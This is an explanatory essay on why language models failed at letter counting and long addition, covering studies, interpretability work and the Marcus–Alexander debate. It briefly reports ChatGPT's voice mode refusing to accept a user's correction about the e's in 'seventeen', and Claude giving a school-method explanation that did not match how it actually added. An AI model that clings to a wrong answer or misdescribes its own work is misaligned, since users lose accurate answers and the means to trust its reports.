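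Datta and colleagues trained a simple classifier to read the count from the network's internal activity, and tested it on words that were not in its training data. They report that the early and middle layers contained the count, and that a few components in the last layers lowered the probability of the right answer. The classifier's success is not very strong evidence by itself that the network computed the count, because the classifier may have learned to add up information about individual letters that the network never combined. The finding about the last layers is more informative because it concerns the network's own output. If that finding is correct, these models had some of the information needed to answer but gave a higher probability to a more common number.

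### What o1 changed

Users could easily get around the problem before anyone retrained a model. According to *A Primer*, GPT-4 and GPT-4o answered correctly if the user first asked for a list of the letters in "strawberry" and then asked how many r's were in the list. Listing the letters deals with both obstacles, since the letters become visible to the model and the work is spread over many runs.

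Xu and Ma measured how much writing out steps helps models count letters. For each of 500 random English words, they asked how many times one of its letters occurred. GPT-4o got 82.4% right with an ordinary prompt and close to 100% when prompted to reason first. The "strawberry" example therefore gave a misleading impression of GPT-4o, which got most such questions right even without written steps. The smaller models in the study scored between 27% and 61% with the ordinary prompt.

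Similarly, models specialised in programming failed when Xu and Ma asked them directly to count the letters, but when told to write a Python program, they wrote one that counted the letters perfectly.

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first public version of o1, in September 2024. Inside the company, it had been known as "Strawberry". Asked how many r's are in "strawberry", the model broke the word up, checked its answer and correctly answered three. *A Primer* reports that this took about 22 seconds. Earlier models could already use this method if someone told them to, but o1-preview had learned to use it without prompting.

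*Decoder-Hybrid-Decoder Architecture for Efficient Reasoning with Long Generation* (2025) includes a reasoning model's working on the misspelt word "strawberrry", which has four r's. The model counts eleven letters and correctly finds r's in positions 3, 8, 9 and 10. It then raises the possibility that the user mistyped "strawberry", and rechecks the spelling several times. Memorising "three" as the answer to questions about strawberries would not explain how the model found those four positions.

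Soon after OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, users posted conversations in which it said that "blueberry" has three b's, when the word has two. These conversations showed that OpenAI's newest product could still get such a question wrong in ordinary use, a year after the "strawberry" error became famous. ChatGPT at the time automatically sent some questions to a fast model and others to a slower reasoning model, both under the name GPT-5, so a screenshot with that label didn't establish that the reasoning model had failed.

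The answer "three" is suspicious because it is also the correct answer to the well-known question of how many r's are in "strawberry". A model that had learned to associate the names of berries with three repeated letters would make this mistake. This explanation is only a guess, and testing it would require asking about many words, including some that aren't names of fruit.

### Is 9.11 larger than 9.9?

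Another question that spread in July 2024 was whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger. GPT-4o and several other models often chose 9.11.

The tokeniser is again one possible reason. In OpenAI's models, it passed on the digits after the decimal point as "11" in one number and "9" in the other. Eleven is larger than nine, but the 9 stands for nine tenths and the 11 for eleven hundredths.

Other explanations concern what the numbers mean in the training text. Software version 9.11 comes after version 9.9, September 11 comes after September 9, and Bible verse 9:11 comes after 9:9, so placing 9.11 after 9.9 would be correct in these settings. The mistake may therefore come from using the wrong convention, and a model that can compare decimals correctly could still make it. A tester can check by asking about 9.90 instead of 9.9, or by saying that the numbers are prices.

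In October 2024, Transluce, a non-profit research lab, used a version of this question to demonstrate a tool for looking inside a neural network. Llama 3.1 gave the wrong answer, that 9.11 is larger than 9.8. The tool showed activity in groups of neurons associated with the September 11 attacks and with Bible verses. When the researchers suppressed those neurons, the model gave the right answer.

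A commenter on *Introducing Transluce* tried the same thing after Llama answered that there are zero "rs" in "berry". The tool showed clusters of neurons related to currency and Indian cities, presumably because "Rs" is an abbreviation for rupees. When the commenter suppressed those neurons, Llama answered two. The model may have failed partly because it misread the question, a problem unrelated to how "berry" is split into tokens.

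These interventions are better evidence than a plausible story about Bible verses because the network's answer changed when they altered it. But a single answer can easily flip by accident, especially when there are only two options. One useful control is to suppress the same number of unrelated neurons. Another is to ask whether 9.11 is larger than 9.1. It is, but a model that now simply prefers the number with fewer digits would answer no.

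In August 2025, users reported that GPT-5, when asked to solve 5.9 = x + 5.11, answered x = −0.21 instead of 0.79. It is harder to attribute an error in an equation to confusion with dates and version numbers, since nobody adds version numbers together.

The wrong answer is not what someone would get by treating the decimals as whole numbers throughout, since 9 − 11 is −2. But there is a simple way to reach it. Suppose the model decides that 5.11 is larger and subtracts 5.90 from it in columns:

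- In the hundredths column, 1 − 0 = 1.
- In the tenths column, 1 − 9 needs a borrow, and 11 − 9 = 2.
- In the units column, 5 − 5 = 0, if the model forgets the borrow.

This gives 0.21, and the model adds a minus sign because it has treated the number being subtracted as the larger one. The reconstruction fits the answer exactly, but it doesn't prove that GPT-5 worked this way. If it did, the old mistake about which decimal is larger had survived in a problem where the numbers can't sensibly be read as dates or version numbers.

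As with "blueberry", the reports contain little evidence of how often GPT-5 made this mistake. Repeating the equation with different numbers, with and without the reasoning mode, would show whether the mistake was persistent or occurred only occasionally in quick answers.

### Three e's in "seventeen"

On 13 September 2026, a content creator known as Husk posted a video of a conversation with ChatGPT's voice mode. Landymore (2026) describes it in *ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted*, an article on the news site Futurism. Husk asked how many e's there are in "seventeen", and ChatGPT said three. It then spelled the word out correctly and again said three. Husk pointed out that there are four, but ChatGPT did not change its answer.

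Hidden letters can't easily explain this error, because ChatGPT had just spoken all nine. Writing out steps usually helps, but here the wrong answer came first. A model builds on its own earlier words, so after answering "three" it may produce more text supporting that answer. Wei and colleagues had found in 2022 that an explanation after the answer did not improve accuracy on word problems. Putting a running count after each e might have worked better than spelling the word again.

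During the conversation, ChatGPT also told Husk that it was running on GPT-6. An OpenAI employee replied to the post that voice mode used an older model, GPT-Live-1, which could pass questions to a more powerful model but hadn't done so this time. A model's statement about its own name is poor evidence of which model is running, because it can't look this up and has to rely on its training and any instructions from the company.

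"Older" also needs some qualification, because OpenAI had launched GPT-Live only two months earlier, on 8 July, and released GPT-Live-1 to outside developers three days before the video. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* calls it the company's smartest voice model yet. It can listen and speak at the same time, and it sends questions that need a web search, deeper reasoning or more complex work to another model, which at launch was GPT-5.5.

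This arrangement may fail on questions like this one. Counting the e's in a word sounds trivial, so a system that delegates only what seems difficult may do the counting itself. People would make the same judgement, since they find counting letters easy. Husk asked why the model hadn't delegated once the user objected, and the employee called that a "good point".

The video shows that ChatGPT's voice mode, as people could use it that week, could fail at a simple count and resist correction. It provides no evidence about GPT-6, which was not the model answering. Landymore accepts that this may let GPT-6 "off the hook", but writes that chatbots remain "as prone as ever" to messing up simple questions. A single conversation can't support that claim about the trend, because it gives no error rate for 2026 and nothing to compare it with.

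The same problem affected earlier coverage of Husk. Sandlin's (2026) Boing Boing article, *ChatGPT failures make for truly hilarious content*, described videos in which voice assistants failed to spell "strawberry" or count to a hundred, and concluded that ChatGPT was as bad at simple tasks as at complicated ones. The article appeared on 9 July, the day after GPT-Live launched, but the videos almost certainly show GPT-Live's predecessors, and one video features three different assistants.

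Critics reasonably reply that most people never choose between models and use whatever the company provides. Someone who relies on voice mode to check a dose or a bill isn't helped if another OpenAI model would have got it right. Landymore asks how many users know that a question may go to an inferior model without notice. OpenAI had also encouraged high expectations. Axios' *OpenAI bets voice will become AI's primary interface with new models* (2026) reported at the launch that voice conversations would now reach the company's best text models.

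That is a strong criticism of the product and of how OpenAI described it. It doesn't support the claim that language models cannot count letters, because that claim should be tested on the strongest model under good conditions. A perfect score from GPT-6 would likewise be no defence of voice mode.

### Did the fixes carry over?

Once a question becomes famous, its answer appears all over the web and developers have a strong incentive to train on it, so a correct answer to "strawberry" is weak evidence that a model can count letters. Rabe and colleagues found that many models had improved on the original question but that recent ones still failed on small variants. Their examples are a few chosen conversations, which show that the improvement had gaps but not how large they were.

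Fu and colleagues gave every model "strawberry" as a solved example, with the correct count of three r's, before asking it about another word. The best model still made mistakes on 17% of the words, and the worst on more than 70%.

Training on many words works better than learning one answer, but the gains can be narrow. Xu and Ma fine-tuned separate copies of Llama 3 on different questions about words, with worked reasoning in the training answers, and then tested each copy on new examples. These are the percentages of right answers:

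| Training | Count one letter | Count all letters | Count different letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.6 | 74.6 | 57.8 |
| Count one letter | 70.4 | 64.4 | 35.0 |
| Count all letters | 28.2 | 74.2 | 22.8 |
| Count different letters | 45.0 | 39.4 | 87.2 |

Training a model to count how often one letter occurs in a word doubled its accuracy on that task, and the gain extended beyond the training examples. But the model got worse at counting all the letters in a word, and much worse at counting the distinct letters. Children who learn to count one letter do not usually lose the ability to count letters in general. Only training on distinct letters helped with another task. It raised accuracy at counting one letter from 34.6% to 45.0%, but badly reduced accuracy at counting all the letters.

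Prompting GPT-4o to reason first generalized much better. It brought accuracy close to 100% on all four of Xu and Ma's tasks, including checking whether a word contains a given string of letters, without training on any of them. Spelling out a word and going through it letter by letter works for any word, even an invented one, as long as the model does this before answering.

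## Adding long numbers in 2026

Developers can train a model on the letters in "strawberry", but no training text can contain more than a tiny fraction of the roughly 10<sup>80</sup> sums of two forty-digit numbers, so a model that reliably gets such sums right must be using a method. In February 2026, Bie and colleagues at Google published *AI-rithmetic*, which tested how well leading models from 2024 and 2025 could add. Every model that worked without code became less accurate as the numbers got longer, and the researchers thought that "scaling alone is not likely to solve the problem".

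### Ten thousand sums per model

For each length from 1 to 100 digits, Bie and colleagues drew 100 random pairs of numbers and asked, "What is A + B? Write just the answer." They ignored commas and passed any reply that contained the right sum, even if the model went on to reject that number, so strict marking can't explain the failures.

GPT-5 stayed above roughly 70% at every length. A model with an independent 99.6% chance of getting each digit right would score about that on hundred-digit numbers. The other models did much worse. Across the six that worked without code, two kinds of mistake alone caused about 18,000 wrong answers out of 60,000. GPT-5 can account for fewer than 2,000 of those, so the other five must have got at least three in ten sums wrong on average. Most of the models already made a noticeable number of mistakes at 20 digits.

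### Shifted digits and borderline carries

Some of the wrong answers are what a person would get by adding the numbers in columns with one of them shifted sideways. For example, 4321 + 1234 is 5555, but if the second number is shifted one place to the right, the sum becomes 43210 + 1234, which is 44444. Bie and colleagues tried shifts of up to ten places in either direction and counted a match if the first six digits agreed with the model's answer. With 20 possible shifts and about a million possible combinations of first six digits, a match is very unlikely to be due to chance.

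The other kind of mistake involves carrying. A column that adds up to 10 passes a 1 to the left, and a column that adds up to 9 does not:

| Sum | Right answer | Wrong carry |
|---|---|---|
| 345 + 254 | 599 | 699 |
| 345 + 255 | 600 | 500 |

The tens digits are 4 and 5 in both sums. In the first, the units carry nothing, so the tens column adds up to 9 and the answer starts with 5. In the second, the units carry a 1, so the tens column adds up to 10 and the answer starts with 6. A model that writes from left to right has to work out the carry before it writes the first digit.

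Bie and colleagues call these "close carry" errors. They used the label only if the first wrong digit was off by one, in the right direction, and next to a column that added up to 9 or 10. A wrong digit picked at random would meet these conditions about 2% of the time.

| Model | Errors of these two kinds | Digits per token | Most common slip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 92.4% | 1 | 1 place |
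| Claude Opus 4.1 | 87.9% | up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-4o | 77.5% | up to 3 | 3 places |
| GPT-5 | 62.9% | up to 3 | varied |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 60.4% | 1 | 1 place |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.6% | 1 | 1 place |

Claude mostly got carries wrong, while GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro mostly misaligned the digits. Some models also gave answers that were far too long, occasionally thousands of digits long.

A survey from the same month, *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (2026), repeats the common view that models rely on superficial pattern-matching instead of arithmetic procedures. These errors look more like a procedure going wrong, as Singh and Strouse had also argued about GPT-3.5. A model that matched each sum to similar ones in its training text would have no obvious reason to slip by exactly three places, or to be off by exactly one next to a column of 9.

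### GPT-5 and multiples of three

GPT-5 was more accurate when the number of digits was divisible by three. Its tokeniser splits numbers into groups of three digits, so any other length leaves one or two digits over. Errors in GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4.1 followed the same pattern, but errors in the models that receive one digit per token did not.

Singh and Strouse had used commas to fix a related problem, but that problem arose when the answer had one more digit than the numbers being added. This happens in about 60% of these sums whatever their length, so it can't explain why 60-digit sums were easier than 61-digit ones. The short token left over at the end is a better candidate. However, Bie and colleagues report that the models with single-digit tokens made errors more often overall. Groups of three digits may help a model track its position, and the leftover digits may undo part of that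 benefit.

### Do the carry errors compound?

If a model gets each borderline carry wrong with probability p, and LeCun's compounding formula applies, it will get n of them right (1 − p)<sup>n</sup> of the time. About one column in five is borderline, so even a small p matters in long sums:

| Chance of getting a borderline carry wrong | 20 digits (4 carries) | 50 digits (10 carries) | 100 digits (20 carries) |
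|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 96% | 90% | 82% |
| 5% | 81% | 60% | 36% |

To test the formula, Bie and colleagues used sums with exactly 15 borderline carries, typically about 75 digits long. For each model, they chose the p that matched its failure rate, then looked at where the first carry error fell. If errors are independent, the chance of getting exactly i carries right before the first error is p(1 − p)<sup>i</sup>. Gemma 3 27B's errors fit this pattern closely and most other models' errors fit it roughly, although several models seldom went wrong at the last borderline carry. GPT-5 made only a handful of carry errors in the sample, too few to say much about the fit.

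This is decent evidence that a carry error in one part of a long sum is mostly unrelated to the difficulty of the rest. But all the sums in the test had the same number of borderline carries, so the test doesn't show that p stays the same as numbers get longer. In multiplication, the error rate per step clearly rose with length.

### Copying errors in Gemini with code

Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution did not show the same decline, because it usually wrote and ran a short Python script to add the numbers. Its remaining errors came from sums where it didn't use the tool, or where it miscopied the result.

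A model can miscopy a number even when it is in the input. Wen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy*, found that newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also failed to copy many long strings of 0s and 1s. They think a model finds its place by looking for earlier text that matches what it has just written, so a repeated stretch can send it to the wrong place. Consistent with this, accuracy fell as the strings became more repetitive. Wen and colleagues deliberately chose repetitive strings, which were also longer than any answer in the addition test. A random hundred-digit number contains few long repeats, so copying it should go wrong much less often.

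### Would scale alone fix it?

Bie and colleagues are doubtful about scale because bigger models generally did better but still made many mistakes on long numbers. Their data can't isolate the effect of size, because the models also differed in training and tokenisers, and the three companies that made them have not disclosed how large most of the models are. OpenAI's 2020 study of GPT-3 was better suited to this question because it compared eight sizes of the same design.

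The instruction to "write just the answer" may also have lowered the scores. Bie and colleagues tried several other prompts, which they don't describe, and found none that did significantly better. They argue that an intelligent system shouldn't depend on the wording as long as the intent is clear. That is reasonable to ask of a product, but a study of what these models can do should also test an explicit instruction to add column by column from the right, since that is the prompt most likely to help.

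The instruction would not have stopped a reasoning model from working through the sum before replying. The paper calls the models it tested frontier reasoning models (GPT-4o and Gemma 3 are not), but does not report how much reasoning each was allowed. A model that added the columns from the right would have each carry by the time it needed it, so a column whose digits sum to 9 would be no harder than one whose digits sum to 7. Claude Opus 4.1 failed mainly on borderline carries, which suggests that it was answering directly. It is harder to tell whether GPT-5 was, because its errors were mostly slips.

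The models were also getting old by the time the paper came out. The newest was from August 2025, and nobody appears to have published the same test on their successors. Tests of other arithmetic suggest that direct answers have improved greatly since then. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) reports that, with reasoning switched off, GPT-5.2 got 23.2% of nested calculations and 33.2% of four-digit products right, while GPT-5.5 got 99.8% and 98.5%. Baherwani and colleagues warn of possible selection effects and advise against using the scores to rank models. Even if the true gap is much smaller, the two releases differed greatly at mental arithmetic.

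None of this shows that size made the difference, and one experiment shows that a small network can add long numbers. In *Don't Train It, Write It*, Rivadeneira Quintero (2026) had an AI agent, Claude Code running Claude Opus 5.5, write addition directly into two Qwen models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. Instead of training the models, the agent designed a circuit for addition, calculated the weights it needed and inserted them as new components in the existing layers. These components detect the lengths of the two numbers, retrieve the two digits in the current column, compute any carry from the columns to the right, and output the resulting digit.

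The agent could try the models only on numbers of up to 12 digits, though it could ask for an overall score at longer lengths. In all ten official attempts, the altered model then got every sum right in a test of 3,000, with numbers of up to 30 digits and no written working. These are the results for the larger model:

| Version of the 1.5-billion-parameter model | 1–12 digits | 13–20 digits | 21–30 digits |
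|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned on 25,600 sums of up to 12 digits | 91.5% | 13.0% | 0.0% |
| With the agent's circuit | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The circuits use only a limited number of columns to the right to work out each carry, so they can also miss one when five to eight columns in a row each add up to 9. A run of five occurs in roughly one in 4,000 random 30-digit sums, which is why the test didn't expose the problem. A perfect score on random numbers can therefore hide the same difficulty that caused Claude's errors, and a fairer test would include sums such as 444444 + 555556.

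A model with half a billion parameters can therefore be enough to add thirty-digit numbers directly. Bie and colleagues would probably accept this, since they say that transformers can in principle do addition exactly and that current models are "not finding reliable implementations". *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson, 2026) checked seven theories of what transformers can do against actual results, and found the same gap between principle and practice across many tasks. Predictions that a task would be hard came true much more often than predictions that it would be easy.

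The claim about scale is therefore plausible if it means that just making a model bigger won't give it a reliable way to add. But it is nearly useless as a forecast about the next model, because companies also change the training data, the training methods and how much the model reasons.

### How models add two-digit numbers

Researchers have looked inside language models to see how they add, mostly using numbers short enough to fit in a token or two. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2025) studied how Llama 3 and similar models answer without writing out steps. They found many neurons that each respond to a simple pattern, such as the answer lying in a certain range or leaving a certain remainder when divided by a given number. Each neuron raises the probability of the answers that fit its pattern. Many answers fit any one pattern, but the right answer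 usually gets the most support overall. The researchers found no part of the network that carries out addition from start to finish.

*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* (Kantamneni and Tegmark, 2025) describes how three mid-sized models store the numbers from 0 to 99. Each number has a position on a helix, a shape like a coiled spring. The distance along the spring gives the number's rough size, and the angle works like the hand of a clock. On a dial with ten marks, a hand that starts at 6 and moves forward 9 marks stops at 5, which is the last digit of 15. The models combine several such dials, with different numbers of marks, to find the sum. Goodfire describes much the same process for 6 + 8, with a model tracking remainders in parallel.

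In *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model* (2025), Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated the answer at around 92. Another computed the last digit, which must be 5 when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9. The number closest to 92 that ends in 5 is 95. This method gives the right answer whenever the estimate is off by less than 5.

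When asked how it got 95, Claude described the school method of adding the units and carrying the 1. It had presumably learned that explanation from text written by people and learned to add in some other way. A model's account of how it adds is therefore poor evidence of its actual method, whether the account sounds sensible or confused.

These methods suit short numbers. Estimating a long sum's size helps with the first few digits and a rule about endings helps with the last one, but every digit in between depends on carries. A model probably needs something more for long numbers, and there is some evidence that it switches methods. Sun, Sun and Shepard (2024), in *Algorithmic Phase Transitions in Language Models*, had Google's small Gemma 2 model add numbers of one to eight digits, and measured how much each attention head contributed to the right answer. Different heads were important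 when the two numbers had the same length, when one of them had a single digit, and when neither was true. The model also did better when the longer number came first, although order doesn't affect a sum. Sun and colleagues conclude that the model has no single general way to add, but their measurements show only which parts of the network matter, and two different sets of heads could be doing similar work.

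### Is this understanding?

A mixture of estimates and dials can still count as addition even though schools don't teach it. People also take shortcuts, such as working out 36 + 59 by adding 60 to 36 and taking away 1. Claude's wrong explanation doesn't show that it can't add, since people often describe their own thinking inaccurately. The better objection is that someone who understands addition knows the same rule applies to numbers of any length.

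Barman, Naim and Asher (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization*, connect this objection to a puzzle from the philosopher Saul Kripke. Imagine someone who has never added a number as large as 57. All their past answers fit ordinary addition, but they also fit an operation Kripke called "quus":

x quus y = x + y if both numbers are below 57, and 5 otherwise.

Kripke's sceptic imagines a person who answers 125 when asked for 68 plus 57, and asks what in that person's past makes 125 right and 5 wrong, since both are consistent with everything the person has done so far. A language model's equivalent of that past is its training text, and Barman and colleagues argue that no finite set of correct answers can show that a model has learned addition rather than something that has only agreed with addition so far.

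This argument against language models proves too much, because it applies equally to people. Kripke's own reply was that other people correct us when we go wrong. Barman and colleagues think such correction helps a model less, because at test time the model faces only a fixed set of questions.

They also tested models by giving them an explicit rule for adding one column at a time from the right and telling them to write out every step. Qwen3-32B got 90 of 100 five-digit sums right, but it followed the rule correctly throughout in only 24 of those. At 35 digits, its accuracy fell to 39%, and Llama 3.1 70B scored zero.

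The 24 out of 90 result is less damning than it looks, because a pupil who botches a teacher's new layout but gets the answer the old way still knows how to add. The drop at 35 digits is stronger evidence, because these models were given the rule and had room to apply it, but still could not keep applying it. However, none of them was a leading model in 2026.

### Proofs and physics from later models

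These failures are striking because AI systems do so well at harder mathematics. In September 2026 OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven for which the Clay Mathematics Institute had offered a million dollars each. Live Science's *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (2026) reported that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. A computer has checked the proof, which shows that the equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster disputes the credit. Scientific American's *ChatGPT just proved another 50-year-old math conjecture* describes how GPT-5.6 Sol settled the cycle double cover conjecture, a famous question about networks, after its users told it not to give up.

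All of this came from models later than those in the addition test. Nobody has published results on long sums for the system that solved Navier–Stokes, so it would be wrong to say that it can't add. The closest thing to a comparison within one model involves GPT-5.2. Bie and colleagues cite a researcher's 2025 report that it had solved an open problem about an algorithm's running time, while Baherwani and colleagues found that it got only a third of four-digit products right. But they tested it with reasoning switched off, and hardly anyone would attempt an open problem that way.

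The two results are compatible. A proof seldom involves adding sixty-digit numbers. Every attempt counted in the addition test, but someone looking for a proof can discard any number of failed attempts, as long as they can recognise the one that works. Google DeepMind's mathematics agent Aletheia wrote a paper on its own and disproved a decades-old assumption, but when researchers ran it on 700 open problems, only 6.5% of its answers were usable, according to The Decoder.

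Physics calculations are a closer match to long addition, because one slip can ruin the final answer. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra on 50 unpublished theoretical physics problems, most of which would take a world expert up to about a day. The model got 49 right. Several of its answers had at first counted as wrong, until the researchers found that the mistakes were in the human solutions.

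People learn arithmetic before higher mathematics, but GPT-5.2's record suggests that language models don't have to. A poor score on long sums is therefore weak evidence about how far a model can go in mathematics, and a model that has produced a celebrated proof may still add two long numbers incorrectly without a tool.

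## The cases compared: what was resolved, by what means, and what can be inferred

Most of the argument about arithmetic between 2019 and 2026 was about twelve kinds of failure. In the table, the time taken runs from the report of a failure to the first strong result at roughly the sizes tested.

| Task and date | Strongest claim | Test conditions | What resolved it | Time taken | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
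| Sums like 3 + 5 (GPT-2, 2019–20) | No model trained only on text could do them | A few random continuations, no examples | Scale | Under a year | Nothing at this size |
| Four- and five-digit sums, two-digit products (GPT-3, 2020) | Five-digit products would take about 400 trillion parameters | Direct answers, up to fifty examples | Scale and training; commas also helped | Under three years | Slips on longer numbers |
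| Sums longer than any in training (T5, 2021) | Neither scale nor data would help | Fine-tuning, direct answers | Position markers on digits, in small specialist networks | Three years | Lengths far beyond those in training |
| Grade-school word problems (GSM8K, 2021) | 80% would take 10<sup>16</sup> parameters | Fine-tuning, calculator | Written-out steps, scale, training | Eight months to reach 78.5% | A few errors, some from faulty questions |
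| Competition problems (MATH, 2021) | 40% would take 10<sup>35</sup> parameters | Mostly direct answers | Written-out steps, scale, training | Fifteen months | Little |
| Long multiplication (GPT-4, 2023) | Transformers may have a built-in limit | Direct answers and written-out steps | Reasoning training | About fifteen months | Much longer products |
| Counting letters (2024) | Models remember but can hardly think | Mostly direct answers, often from an unnamed model | Written-out steps | Same year | Quick answers, voice mode |
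| 9.11 or 9.9 (2024) | None in particular; people shared it as an oddity | Direct answers, few trials | Unclear | – | A similar slip in GPT-5 |
| Word problems with an irrelevant clause (2024) | Language models cannot reason logically | Worked examples, written-out steps | Reasoning training, partly | – | o1-preview missed 23% |
| Products of nine to thirteen digits (o1, o3-mini, 2024–25) | The model has no idea what the algorithm is | Written-out steps, no tool | Tools | At once | Reliability without a tool |
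| Tower of Hanoi (2025) | "Fundamental barriers" to general reasoning | Every move listed, no program | Tools | At once | Listing the moves |
| Sums of up to 100 digits (2026) | Scale alone is unlikely to fix them | "Write just the answer" | Tools | At once | Alignment and carries without a tool |

### Three ways to count

The number of failures that have gone away depends on the standard used. Critics usually quote a single question, researchers test a range of problem sizes, and the argument about understanding concerns a rule that should work at any size.

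| What has to be solved | Cases it applies to | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| The exact example people quoted | 6 | 4 |
| The task at the size tested, without a tool | 12 | 7 |
| The task at the size tested, with a tool allowed | 12 | 10 |
| The general procedure at any length, without a tool | 8 | 0 |

Six of the failures are each represented by a single question. Models have since answered four of these questions correctly: the trophies, the dogs in the kennel, the r's in "strawberry" and a thirteen-digit product. Current models very likely get the other two (the kiwis and 9.11) right, but the studies of those questions used models from 2024.

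In the second count, a task is solved if some later system, or the same one under better conditions, got roughly nine in ten problems right. Counting all of the first seven rows of the table as solved is somewhat generous, because the networks that added numbers longer than any in training could do nothing else, and GPT-4o counted letters almost perfectly only when told to reason first. If systems can use a tool, the last three rows also count as solved. A tool doesn't help with irrelevant clauses, because the difficulty there is choosing which calculation to do.

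Eight of the cases involve a procedure that can continue indefinitely, such as adding or counting. No language model has been shown to carry out any of these at every length. The closest results come from a network that multiplied on a grid and from small networks with an external memory.

A score of zero on the largest problems does not by itself show that a system lacks a general rule, since a person who sometimes slips and never checks will also fail once the problems are long enough. A better test is whether the error rate per step stays the same as the problems grow. If it does, the system is applying one rule imperfectly. In GPT-4 and o1-mini the rate rose with the length of the numbers, and in Claude 3.7 Sonnet it rose with the number of disks. These increases are better evidence against a general rule than a score of zero on twenty-digit products.

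These fractions don't measure how often language models succeed, because famous failures are not a random sample. Suppose people ask a model a million easy questions and it gets 99.9% of them right, with errors falling at random. People could then post a thousand mistakes online. If someone reran those thousand questions on the same model, it would get about 999 right and seem to have been fixed. Ernest Davis made a version of this objection to Scott Alexander's retest of six prompts that the original GPT-3 had failed.

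Training on famous questions also inflates the first count. Researchers seldom write papers about errors that disappear within weeks, so the published errors are more persistent than average, which biases the count the other way. The number of rows is partly arbitrary. Four of the twelve are about addition, and merging them would change the fractions.

### "Within a year or two"

In a June 2022 post on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander described a cycle. A company shows off a new AI. A critic, usually Gary Marcus, finds trivial tasks it fails at and argues that they require true intelligence. Months or years later, a bigger model can do them, and the critics move on to slightly less trivial ones. Alexander wrote that each deficiency Marcus had listed "gets corrected within a year or two, in the next GPT model".

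Alexander thought that Marcus's examples failed to prove Marcus right, but he did not take the pattern as proof that Marcus was wrong. He gave the example of ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s, which would greet a user again if the user typed "Hello" in the middle of an hour-long conversation. A programmer could easily fix that, but a critic who had complained about it would still be right that ELIZA had no intelligence.

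Seven of the twelve failures came after Alexander's essay, so they are a fairer test of it than the examples he started from. Models overcame two of them, GPT-4's multiplication and the letter counting, within two years without a tool. They overcame three more as soon as users let them run a program. Two of those three, the Tower of Hanoi and the hundred-digit sums, are still less than two years old. This record fits his rule of thumb fairly well, but not perfectly.

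The essay was less accurate about why the failures were resolved. Its full title says that size solves flubs, and Alexander expected the next version of the image generator DALL-E to be "a lot bigger but otherwise basically no different". Only the tiny sums clearly fit that description. Written-out steps mattered for the word problems, the multiplication and the letters, and position markers solved a problem that larger T5 models had not. Size often helped a model use these methods, but in most of the cases size alone was not enough.

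Marcus accepted that the models had become more likely to answer any given example correctly, but he saw "zero qualitative change" and attributed the improvement to larger collections of text. He argued that the general problem remained even as particular errors disappeared, so anyone who tried could still break the models easily. Around that time, people were excited about adding "Let's think step by step" to prompts. Davis got this technique to fail on his first attempt by asking when Sally's cow, which had died the day before, would be alive again. GPT-3 reasoned that a new cow takes nine months to be born and answered nine months.

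Marcus also acknowledged that, without proper access to GPT-3, he and Davis had tried too few prompts to have more than a "pretty good hunch", and that any single example might be unreliable.

He then offered Alexander a bet. If OpenAI gave him and Davis unrestricted access to GPT-4, and it was basically the same design with more data, they would find "lots of examples" of failures in physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day, though the prompts might have to be three paragraphs long instead of one. Alexander declined because he expected them to win. GPT-4 later correctly answered fifteen of the problems that GPT-3 had failed, as Alexander would have expected, but the bet was about finding new failures.

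The bet could not have settled much anyway, because it did not define "lots", and two clever people with a day to spare can find lots of mistakes in almost anything. A better version would fix the type of question in advance, so that no one could stretch "the same kind of error" to fit whatever turned up, and would count failures per hundred attempts.

Alexander's own forecasts were easier to prove wrong. He put the chance at 97% that a language model would appear before 2030 that Marcus would call significantly better, and at 66% that one would appear that made few or no embarrassing errors in practical reasoning, perhaps few enough to beat a ten-year-old. The two disagreed less than their exchange made it seem. Alexander gave only a 40% chance that human-level AI would need no further paradigm shift, and Marcus's next reply, *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?*, began "Probably so."

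Arithmetic problems have a natural measure of difficulty, the number of digits, which the debate over common sense lacked. The failures people wrote about went from one-digit sums in 2019 to four-digit sums in 2020, four-digit products in 2023 and thirteen-digit products in 2025. Alexander can cite the increase in digits, though Marcus can reply that there was a failure at every stage. If this were the only evidence, Alexander would have the stronger case, because the failures eventually involve sums that no one would do by hand.

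But later errors were not all on harder problems. The "strawberry" question came a year after the long multiplications and is much easier for a person. So is the "seventeen" question, which ChatGPT's voice mode got wrong in 2026. These errors support Marcus's complaint better than failures at long multiplication do, because they are new failures at tasks a child can do. They are weaker support for his diagnosis that the systems lack a model of the world, which makes it hard to explain why spelling the word out first usually fixed them.

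### Probes and forecasts

The psychologist Steven Pinker, writing the same summer, thought that people were treating two questions as one. The first, from cognitive science, is whether humans think and speak the way GPT-3 does. The second, from engineering, is whether making such models bigger is the way to build humanlike AI. Pinker took the tests by Marcus and Davis as attempts to answer the first. He argued that they were using the tests to probe a hypothesis and did not have to rest their case on them as benchmarks or long-term bets.

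On this view, it is fair to invent a harder test once a model passes the old one, as scientists do with any theory. Pinker also had evidence besides the models' mistakes. GPT-3 trained on about half a trillion words, which he put at 10,000 years of continuous speech, whereas children do pretty well after three years. Hearing children of deaf parents do not pick up spoken language from radio and television, so children seem to need a social setting that GPT-3 never had.

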